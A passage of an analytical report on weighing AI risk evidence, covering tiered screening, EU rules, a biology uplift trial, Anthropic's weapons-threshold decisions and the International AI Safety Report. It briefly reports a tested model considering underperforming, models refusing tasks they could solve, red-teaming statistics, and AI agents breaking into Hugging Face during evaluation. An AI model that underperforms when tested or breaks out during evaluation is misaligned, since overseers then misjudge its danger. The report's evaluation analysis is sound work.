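Mougan and colleagues generalise the approach into tiered testing, much like the staged tests the AI Security Institute proposed in 2024. In their version, evaluators move to a heavier test if the results are unclear, the model gets close to the maximum score, or the risk looks higher than expected. They stop once they are confident enough in their risk estimate.

An example with invented numbers shows what this saves and risks. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and a screening test flags 95% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones. Screening costs 1 unit per model and full testing costs 20. Flagged models get the full test, and the rest get no further testing.

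The chance that a cleared model is dangerous follows from Bayes' rule:

*P*(dangerous | cleared) = *d*(1 − *s*) / [*d*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)]

Here *d* is the share of all models that are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous models that the screen flags, and *f* is the share of harmless models that it flags. With the numbers above, the result is 0.0025 / 0.7625, or about 0.3%. In a second case, the evaluators put less effort into elicitation, so the screen flags only 60% of dangerous models. The table shows both cases for 10,000 models.

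| Invented example, 10,000 models | Screen flags 95% of dangerous models | Screen flags 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 475 | 300 |
| Dangerous models cleared | 25 | 200 |
| Harmless models flagged | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Harmless models cleared | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 20% | 13.6% |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Average cost per model | 5.75 | 5.40 |

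With the better screen, tiered testing costs 5.75 units per model on average, compared with 20 for testing every model in full. With weak elicitation, eight times as many dangerous models get through. The average cost also falls slightly because fewer models go on to the full test, so a regulator that looked only at costs would think the worse screen was an improvement.

The assumed share of dangerous models matters as much as the quality of the screen. If 30% of models were dangerous instead of 5%, a model cleared by even the better screen would have a 2.6% chance of being dangerous. This supports the advice to consider a model's risk profile, and suggests that a screen suitable for ordinary models may be too weak for the most capable ones.

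Weak elicitation can easily make a dangerous model look harmless. In Ristea and Mavroudis's tests, o1-preview sometimes refused tasks that it later solved. An evaluator who stopped at the refusal would have recorded a failure. In another task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the vulnerable part of the server but never produced a web address long enough to trigger the error. An attacker who noticed this could have lengthened the address by hand. Neither case is the convincing and unambiguous failure that Mougan and colleagues require before a test that takes little effort can rule out danger.

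A second screen helps if it catches dangerous models that the first one misses. Suppose the evaluators use two screens that each flag 60% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and send a model to full testing if either flags it. If the screens' errors are independent, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous falls from 2.6% to 1.3%, while the average cost rises from 5.40 to 9.68 units. If both screens miss the same models because the same team failed to draw out their abilities, the second screen adds cost without catching any more dangerous models. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, has proposed combining two kinds of trigger, one based on a model's capabilities and the other on safety benchmarks.

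In practice, nobody knows these detection rates. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. That is far too few to estimate a miss rate of a few per cent by counting cases. Evaluators could instead run the screen on models already known to have a dangerous ability, or give full tests to some models the screen cleared, to see what it missed.

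The example also assumes that someone can put a value on the information. One way, from decision theory, is to value a test by how much it improves the decisions that follow, which depends on the chance of danger and the harm a mistake would do. In the invented example, a full test of a cleared model costs 20 units and has a 25 in 7,625 chance of finding a danger. If the full test never misses and finding the danger prevents the harm, the test is worth its cost when the harm would exceed 6,100 units, the cost of 305 full tests. With the weaker screen, the harm needs to exceed only 780 units, the cost of 39 full tests. Both thresholds are low for a catastrophic risk, which is a reason to require the full test even after a good screening result.

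In practice, regulators have none of these numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which connect uncertain factors through probabilities, to help set thresholds for cyber risk. Such a method would make a regulator's assumptions visible, but the regulator would still have to estimate how often models are dangerous and how much harm they would do.

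Burdens are also difficult to compare because Ristea and Mavroudis give the cost of testing each model, while Wang and colleagues give the total for their whole study. Neither figure covers the staff time a developer would need. Mougan and colleagues ask researchers to document how effective and burdensome their tests are and to compare them with alternatives, which would be an easy improvement.

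### Precaution and the Code of Practice

EU law also has a precautionary principle, under which regulators may act against a serious risk before the science is settled. Mougan and colleagues use it to answer the worry that proportionality will lead to too little testing. They argue that when the evidence is uncertain, the need to keep testing until there is adequate confidence in the risk estimate should carry considerable weight against the burden of testing.

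This is a good answer when evaluators know they are uncertain. It helps less when a poor screen gives them false confidence, because they will stop testing without realising anything is wrong. Precaution therefore has to apply to the quality of the screen as well as the decision to stop testing.

The Code of Practice has a stronger safeguard. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and a board of EU member states have accepted it as an adequate way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

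Measure 1.2 of that chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, sets out when developers run lighter and heavier tests. They run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. A trigger might be a certain amount of training, a new stage of development or wider access for users. If these tests, monitoring after release or reports of serious incidents give cause for concern, the developer must assess the risks more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full assessment.

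After a good result on a light test, a developer must usually still complete the full assessment before the model goes on the market, though the developer may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. Light tests under Measure 1.2 therefore mostly bring deeper testing forward, whereas in the invented example they replace it. If a light test misses a danger, deeper testing usually just happens later under Measure 1.2, but in the example a dangerous model can pass without it.

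A model needs no independent external evaluation for a given risk if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already qualified as a safe reference. To use this exception, the developer must show that the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a small margin of error, on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other reason to think the risk has materially increased. Because light benchmarks replace the external evaluation here, the calculation of missed dangers applies.

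The Code's rules on elicitation partly reflect this difference. In a full assessment, evaluators must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out the model's abilities. The same standard applies to benchmarks used for the exception, but not to ordinary lighter-touch evaluations, so an early screen may miss a danger that an attacker could bring out. The full assessment before release should catch it, but by then the developer may already have used the model internally for months. The Code also requires developers to include a safety margin for weak elicitation when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but it does not specify the size.

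Developers have a lot of control over this process. They choose and justify their own trigger points, run or commission the tests, and pay for them. The AI Office receives the full plan and a report on the model. This is cheaper than having officials design every test, but it lets developers, who bear the burden of testing, make the first judgment about how much is proportionate.

The Code's concessions to smaller companies mostly concern paperwork. These companies may put less detail in their reports and can ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation. The Code also says that testing and documentation should be proportionate to the risk at each stage, and that precaution matters most where scientific data are poor. Reconciling these two principles requires interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on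 who inside a company should be responsible for managing risk, interprets the Code in light of both proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a legal rule should have practical effect. Applied to testing, *effet utile* would count against an interpretation so lenient that the evaluations no longer revealed much about the risk.

### Reasonableness as a limit on risk management

Lawyers had already debated how far developers should go to reduce risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, examined a draft rule requiring developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to reduce risks "as far as possible". These systems fall under a different part of the AI Act from general-purpose models, and the paper covers risk management as a whole. But deciding how much testing to require raises the same problem,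 because a developer can always run another test, just as it can always add another precaution.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the draft rule would fail in practice, citing what had happened with medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers consider costs when deciding how far to reduce a risk. The standard then changed to exclude economic considerations in Europe. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer had done enough. The stricter wording also encouraged companies to hide how they made decisions, and one consultancy advised them to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

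They preferred a standard of reasonableness, borrowed from the law of negligence. Courts in common-law countries consider how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of 5 km/h would prevent many accidents but make driving almost pointless. Courts rarely put exact numbers on these factors and mostly look for an obvious mismatch between the risk and the precautions.

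This is close to the balancing step in Mougan and colleagues' framework, where only a manifest imbalance rules out a test. Reasonableness also depends on the effect on a model's usefulness, which matters more for safeguards than for tests because a safeguard can make a useful model permanently less useful, while a test can delay it. The proportionality framework is better suited to choosing between tests, because its necessity step requires a comparison with less burdensome alternatives.

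Fraser and Bello y Villarino also suggest a clearer way to favour caution, the British standard of reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". This excuses a company from a precaution only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. On some interpretations, the disproportion a company must accept grows with the risk. Suppose the regulator in the invented example required a test unless it cost more than ten times its expected benefit. A full test of a cleared model would then be justified once the potential harm exceeded 610 units with the better screen, or 78 with the weaker one. The factor of ten is arbitrary, but publishing such a factor would give developers a clearer idea of what to expect than promising to give precaution "considerable weight".

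Both papers accept that the final decision involves values as well as science, but they differ on who should contribute to it. Mougan and colleagues mainly call for better research and advice from scientists. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want a regulator with political legitimacy to guide decisions about acceptable risk, with input from the people those risks affect. They worry that companies will resolve doubts in favour of lower costs, and that technical standards bodies lack the expertise and the mandate to make these choices for the public. The Code lists community consultations as one possible source of information but leaves developers to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office is the check on that decision. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information and, if that is insufficient, evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's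 First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

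## Combining evidence on one risk: whether AI helps people make biological weapons

Proportionality helps a regulator choose which tests to require, but it does not settle what to conclude when the results conflict, as they do on whether AI models help people make biological weapons. Leading models outscore human experts on written virology tests, and experts who work with the models often describe real help. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI completed the work about as rarely as novices with only the internet. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to combine these results into one judgement.

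### What each kind of evidence measures

The Virology Capabilities Test is a knowledge benchmark that has questions about fixing problems in laboratory procedures. Human experts average 22.1% on it. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 44%, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached 58% by September 2026. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that require both biology and programming, and leading models match or exceed experts on those too. Neither benchmark involves a novice trying to use the model's knowledge.

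Expert red-teaming involves a person, but usually one who already has the relevant skills. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, note that these exercises tend to end once the model produces something harmful. Testers rarely check what the same person could have done with a search engine, so the results cannot show how much the model added.

Uplift studies make that comparison directly. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. The usual measure is the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means no uplift. If people succeed only with AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest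 scrutiny.

Trials that test whether AI helps people make biological weapons are uncommon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have run one. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan on paper.

### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this question in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. Together, the tasks model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a substitute. Three of the five formed the core sequence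 of tasks. Participants received objectives but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use.

A statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Both groups first had four hours of training in using AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. It advised on the design but had no authority over it.

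| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (*P* = 0.059) |
| Typical task, from a later Bayesian model | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The difference on the core sequence was not statistically significant. But the interval includes completion rates from a quarter of the internet-only rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the result does not show that AI made no difference.

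The trial was imprecise because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only nine people completed the sequence. Two more completions in the AI group would have put that group ahead. At the completion rate they saw without AI, a doubling of the odds would have meant about 12% of the AI group finishing. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

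The trial is more informative about very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to design a study around the smallest uplift that would worry them, and give a fivefold increase as an example. An increase of that size is well outside the trial's interval. They also want researchers to use an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect falls within limits set in advance, instead of just reporting "no significant difference".

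The Bayesian model in the last row pools the results of all five tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and between people, and estimates an 85.5% chance that AI helped at least a little. The model uses much more information than nine completions can provide, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a test they had planned. At 21 of the 22 steps they tracked within the tasks, a larger share of the AI group got that far. The AI group also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. These results suggest but do not prove that AI gave a modest benefit, and that eight weeks were too short for it to lead to more completions.

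The models in the trial included o3, which scores twice the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why such knowledge helped so little. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Participants may also not have used the models fully, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

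### Why the result does not carry over to newer models

The trial covers only models released by August 2025, and GPT-5 came out only two weeks before the trial ended. Later models know more and make different mistakes, and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The researchers made some things easier than they would be in reality by supplying an equipped laboratory and splitting the work into separate tasks. But a real attacker might have more time, training or help than the participants.

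Human trials take months, and new AI models may come out before the results do. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to forecast uplift from cheaper benchmark scores, using a statistical model fitted to past trials. Their method would need several trials covering AI models of different ability. A single laboratory trial, in which high benchmark scores went with little measurable uplift, is not enough to reliably predict the uplift at higher scores.

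Later studies have been smaller or have not involved laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. The review suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical experiments. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

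Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either the company's own model or a rival, Kimi K3, to write a plan. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection acknowledged that the results were not statistically significant and were affected by an outlier, but still concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. A small comparison between two AI models cannot show this by itself, because both might help novices. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

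### Turning results into odds

An evaluation body can make its reasoning explicit with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not real. A ratio above 1 makes the danger more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. Bayes' rule combines several results:

final odds = starting odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃

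This simple form works only if the results are independent, meaning that if you already knew whether the danger was real, learning one result would not help you predict the others.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluation body starts by giving a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a model gives novices dangerous uplift. It judges that if the model does, a high benchmark score is three times as likely as it would be otherwise, a worrying red-team report is twice as likely, and a trial that detects no uplift is half as likely.

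| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability if all sources are independent | Probability if the red-team report adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | – | 10% | 10% |
| Benchmark | 3 | 25% | 25% |
| Red-team report | 2, or 1 if it adds nothing | 40% | 25% |
| Null trial | 0.5 | 25% | 14% |

The last column shows the case where the red-teamers took their questions from the benchmark, so their report adds no new evidence. Counting it as new would raise the final estimate from about 14% to 25%.

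Real sources overlap in less obvious ways. The non-profit SecureBio helped build all three of the automated tests that Anthropic uses for known biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic also ran its red-teaming, its uplift trials and those automated tests on the same early version of a model, from which it had removed the training to refuse harmful requests. It noticed that this version still sometimes considered refusing or underperforming. Anthropic thought the effect was too small to matter, but if Anthropic was wrong, all of these results would have been too low.

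The same arithmetic shows that a null result may be only weak evidence. If AI doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, Hong and colleagues' trial had a 64% chance of finding no significant effect. If AI had no effect, the chance was about 95%. The likelihood ratio for a null result is therefore about 0.67, which would lower a 50% probability of a doubling to about 40%. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, so a null result would lower a 50% probability of a tripling to about 22%. The actual counts slightly favoured the internet group, which would lower both probabilities somewhat further.

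### When nothing goes wrong in testing

Tests of safeguards often find no failures. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a protected model, and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no successes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After *n* attempts with no successes, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/*n*.

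A limit of 1% is not very reassuring, since an attacker can keep trying. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs. Those runs would also have to be independent and resemble real attacks. Rewording one prompt 300 times may amount to only a few independent trials.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the security vendor APIsec, applies likelihood ratios to this problem. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by only about a quarter. For rates near 1 in 100,000, the same result barely changes the odds.

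An attack that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can provide more evidence than a larger set of prompts. In Kaur's example, an attack works 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. One failed attempt then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the attack instead worked 85% of the time on safe models, a failed attempt would reduce those odds by only a third. Evaluators therefore need to test their attacks on models of known safety, but few published success rates account for how the attacks perform on such models. Evaluators can also look at evidence that does not depend on counting failures, such as how the safeguards are built, whether monitoring would catch a breach, and how hard it would be to steal the model.

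### How Anthropic decided in June and September 2026

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose skills are the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. In June 2026 Anthropic applied both thresholds to Claude Mythos 5, which it also released for general use, with safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. In September it applied them to Mythos 5.1.

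| | June: Mythos 5 | September: Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | strongest model the experts had assessed | biologists' median rating 2 out of 4; two chemists rated it like a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0 |
| Planning exercise | two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams | specialists slightly ahead, but graders could not reliably tell the groups apart |
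| CB-1 | treated as reached | treated as reached |
| CB-2 | not reached, but close | not reached |

On CB-1, Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident whether either model qualified. In June it wrote that it would treat the model as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe, and a null trial as weak as Hong and colleagues' could not meet it. Anthropic then relied on protections such as filters, access controls and security against theft. It admitted that it had put the coverage of its filters ahead of their precision, and imprecise filters block legitimate research. This seems a reasonable trade-off for a catastrophic risk, and it allows the model to be released with protections before anyone settles exactly how much novices gain.

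Whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 was harder to judge. The strongest single piece of evidence that it might have came from a harmless planning exercise, in which pairs of biologists and AI experts designed a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three teams included a plant disease specialist or similar expert, and three had generalist biologists. Graders estimated that the work the teams did in 16 hours would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

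This evidence is suggestive but thin. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would still take the top two of six places by chance in one exercise out of five. Every team also had AI, so the exercise tested whether AI removes the specialists' advantage, but not how much AI helped either group. The time saved was the graders' estimate. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, although the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

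Anthropic treated Mythos 5's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement as evidence that it had not reached CB-2. The model mostly recombined published knowledge, and it carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive results on short tests because AI often does worse in real work, which is consistent with what Hong and colleagues found among novices. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It still restricted access to the model's most advanced biology abilities.

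Anthropic listed its inability to test the model's biological designs in a laboratory alongside the model's weaknesses. This part of its reasoning is unconvincing because the untested designs might work or fail. The lack of testing should widen the uncertainty without counting for either side.

The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agreed that the September model probably had not reached CB-2. But it criticised Anthropic for relying on the subjective judgements of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic allowed the model, so the test may have understated the model's ability. They also found no sign that an independent body had checked the CB-2 decision,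 although Anthropic had given outsiders a version of the model to assess for other risks. Anthropic set the thresholds, ran most of the tests and weighed the results. Under the process it described in June, one of its officers also makes the final determination.

### Three ways to combine the evidence

Numerical updating, as in the example above, requires a body to state how much each source moved its judgement, so critics can change one number and see whether the conclusion still holds. With starting odds of 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 9, the same three likelihood ratios give 43% instead of 25%. But nobody has counted how often red-teamers write worrying reports about harmless models, so a likelihood ratio of 2 for such a report is a guess, and the final percentage looks more exact than the estimates behind it. The method also treats uplift as a yes or no question, although uplift comes in degrees.

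A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For a model that might help novices make biological weapons, the main claim could be that release adds little to the risk of a biological attack. The developer might support it with four claims: the filters block nearly all dangerous requests, monitoring catches people who get past them, thieves cannot copy the model, and the company can respond quickly when something goes wrong. Anthropic's handling of CB-1 has roughly this form, since Anthropic assumes the model has the dangerous ability and bases its argument on the protections.

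This makes it easy to see what each piece of evidence is for, and which claim loses its support if a test turns out to be faulty. But a tidy argument can hide how the uncertainty in each claim adds up. If the main claim needs all four supporting claims, and each has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 66%. The argument can also leave out a route to harm that its author didn't consider, and the author is usually a developer who wants to release the model.

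In structured judgement, a panel of experts reviews the evidence and rates it on a common scale. Anthropic's red-teamers rate uplift from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches, to 4, for rare insights that a world-leading expert could give. Experts can consider things that are hard to quantify, such as whether a plan would work in a real laboratory. But the final rating depends on who chose the panel, and it can hide disagreement and the reasons for it. The September chemists' ratings appear to correspond to 3, 3 and 0, which gives a median of 3 and a mean of 2. A reader couldn't tell from either number that one chemist found the model useless, and three ratings are too few to show whether that chemist was mistaken or had noticed something the others missed.

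A body can use each method where it is strongest. It could set out the argument as a safety case, put numbers on the parts for which it has counts, such as safeguard test results, and ask a panel of experts to judge the rest. The experts should record their ratings and reasons separately before they discuss them, so that one confident expert doesn't sway the others and make a single opinion look like several independent ones. The body should then publish the range of their views along with the conclusion.

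### What an outsider needs to know

None of this helps an outsider who cannot tell how a developer ran its tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria. Many of them cover basic facts that any benchmark report should include, such as the version of the model, the number of questions and the margin of error. Others help a reader to weigh the result against different evidence:

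- which threat the test is relevant to, and what score would indicate or rule out a dangerous ability;
- an example question and answer;
- how human experts did on the test, who they were, and how their conditions differed from the model's;
- how far graders agreed with each other;
- what evidence would overturn the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer fixed this in advance;
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them.

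Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues let developers keep them out of the public report if an independent body, such as a government institute, confirms in a statement that it has seen them.

Reed and colleagues, who all helped to create the STREAM standard, compared it with three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports predate the standard and were among the most detailed then available. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the developer would change its conclusion. The assessments involved some subjective judgement, but two people assessed most tests separately,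 and the companies had a chance to object.

Missing details could change how a reader understood a result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a moderate improvement. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts faced a harder format on one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an easier, multiple-choice form of the Virology Capabilities Test. On the harder form that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement that the easier form did not show.

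Anthropic's 2026 reports do better on some points. They give expert baselines, name the scores that would count as notable, and disclose that one expert disagreed. But a notable score does not commit Anthropic to anything, since Mythos 5 passed several of these thresholds without changing the CB-2 decision. Anthropic can also change the thresholds. In June, a model reached "high concern" on a DNA design test if it succeeded by every method for at least one of ten pathogens. In September, it had to do so for all ten. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that a good score shows the designs would work. The September report is also inconsistent about which version of the model Anthropic tested. Its summary says all the evaluations used the final version, while the section on biological and chemical risks says participants in the human-run tests generally used an earlier one.

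STREAM's first version would catch only some of these problems, because its criteria cover benchmarks alone and assess how well developers report a test, not how good the test is. It includes preliminary guidance on uplift studies but no criteria for expert red-teaming or planning exercises, which Anthropic relied on most in its CB-2 decisions.

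## Reviewing a whole field's evidence: the International AI Safety Report

Anthropic's decisions about Mythos concerned one company's models, but governments also need to know what research shows about AI in general. The best-known attempt to inform them is the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews existing research and assesses what it shows overall, without testing any models itself.

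The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is written for policymakers who face what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Who writes the report and who checks it

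The report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British government commissioned it, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and has ultimate responsibility for it.

More than 30 people write the report, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A full draft then goes to advisers nominated by governments, senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose models the report discusses. The writers decide which comments to accept, so neither a company nor a government can veto a finding.

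The listed nominators for the 2026 edition are 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Australia's representative was Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*. China is on the list but the United States is not, although American companies build many of the leading models. The advisers give only technical feedback and do not endorse any policy.

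The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the report but uses a slower process. Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, which makes the findings harder for them to disown later. The AI report has a lighter process, so it could cover evidence up to December 2025 and still come out in February 2026, but no government has committed itself to the findings.

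Britain's AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, with more staff at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The AI Security Institute also tests models, so the government that supports the review produces some of the evidence under review. The main safeguard is that the writers have full discretion over the content. One of the writers, Vasilios Mavroudis, also co-created HonestCyberEval, a hacking test on which the report charts models' scores. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but readers should know about them.

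An annual report is also too slow. Bengio (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first of two interim updates, that significant changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks. That update came out in October 2025 and covered new capabilities, and the second followed on 25 November and covered safeguards and risk management. The 2026 edition still became outdated within months. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported AI systems carrying out a real-world cyberattack from start to finish. By that summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face.

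### From seven experiments to one sentence

Bengio and colleagues describe uncertainty in ordinary words, such as "strong", "mixed" or "limited" evidence, and list the gaps in what researchers know about each risk. Where experts disagree, they describe the competing views. On jobs, for example, they write that some economists expect new work to offset the losses, while others think automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. They do not say how many economists hold each view. They report that early evidence shows no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for junior workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

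The International AI Safety Report's findings on persuasion show how a result changes between the studies and the summary. The chapter presents seven experiments as a representative sample, but only three of them compared AI with people.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in belief with AI | Change in belief with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political propaganda | 8,221 | 21.2 points | 23 points |
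| Written arguments on policy | 25,982 | 9 points | 8 points |
| Conversations about trivia | 1,242 | 17 points | 9 points |

The largest experiment, with 76,977 participants, found a change of 12 points after conversations with AI but did not compare AI with humans. From these and other studies, Bengio and colleagues conclude in the chapter body that AI can persuade at least as well as non-experts and can match experts at writing fixed text. In the key points at the start of the chapter, they keep the comparison with non-experts and caution that evidence from real-world settings is limited. They shorten this to one sentence in the report's executive summary, writing that in experiments AI-generated content "can be as effective as human-written content" at changing beliefs.

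The short version is cautious, but it leaves out which humans AI can match. A more important change turns a statement about what researchers know into one about the world. In the body of the chapter, Bengio and colleagues write that there is limited systematic evidence that real-world manipulation by AI is widespread or effective, but in the executive summary they write that such use is "not yet widespread". Part of the evidence is that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media comes from AI, but successful manipulation may never be flagged.

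### Certifying a study and combining studies

A review like this involves two separate jobs, certification and synthesis. Certification means judging whether a particular study is credible, for example by checking whether the trivia experiment measured changes in belief properly. Synthesis means working out what the studies show together, such as what it means that AI did much better than people at trivia but slightly worse at propaganda.

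An evaluation body can be good at testing but bad at combining evidence, or the reverse. Sound experiments can still mislead as a group if all of them took place in artificial conditions, or if researchers published only the striking results. A careful synthesis of faulty studies is also worth little.

Many fields use peer review to help certify research. In AI, much of the evidence comes from preprints and company reports, and waiting for journals would leave out the newest models. For the first edition, the writers therefore also judged sources themselves, considering how original and influential each one was and whether it was open about its methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. This let them use recent evidence, but influence is a weak sign of quality because a famous company's report can attract attention whether or not its methods are sound.

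### Grading evidence as medicine does

Medicine has a more formal system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers use it to rate their certainty about each effect of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. Each rating covers all the studies of that effect together and takes into account judgements about the individual studies.

The rating usually starts at high for randomised trials and at low for observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning treatments. Reviewers can lower it by one or two levels for each of five problems:

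- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies;
- inconsistency, meaning results that differ for no clear reason;
- indirectness, meaning that the people, treatments or outcomes differ from those in question;
- imprecision, meaning too little data for a firm estimate;
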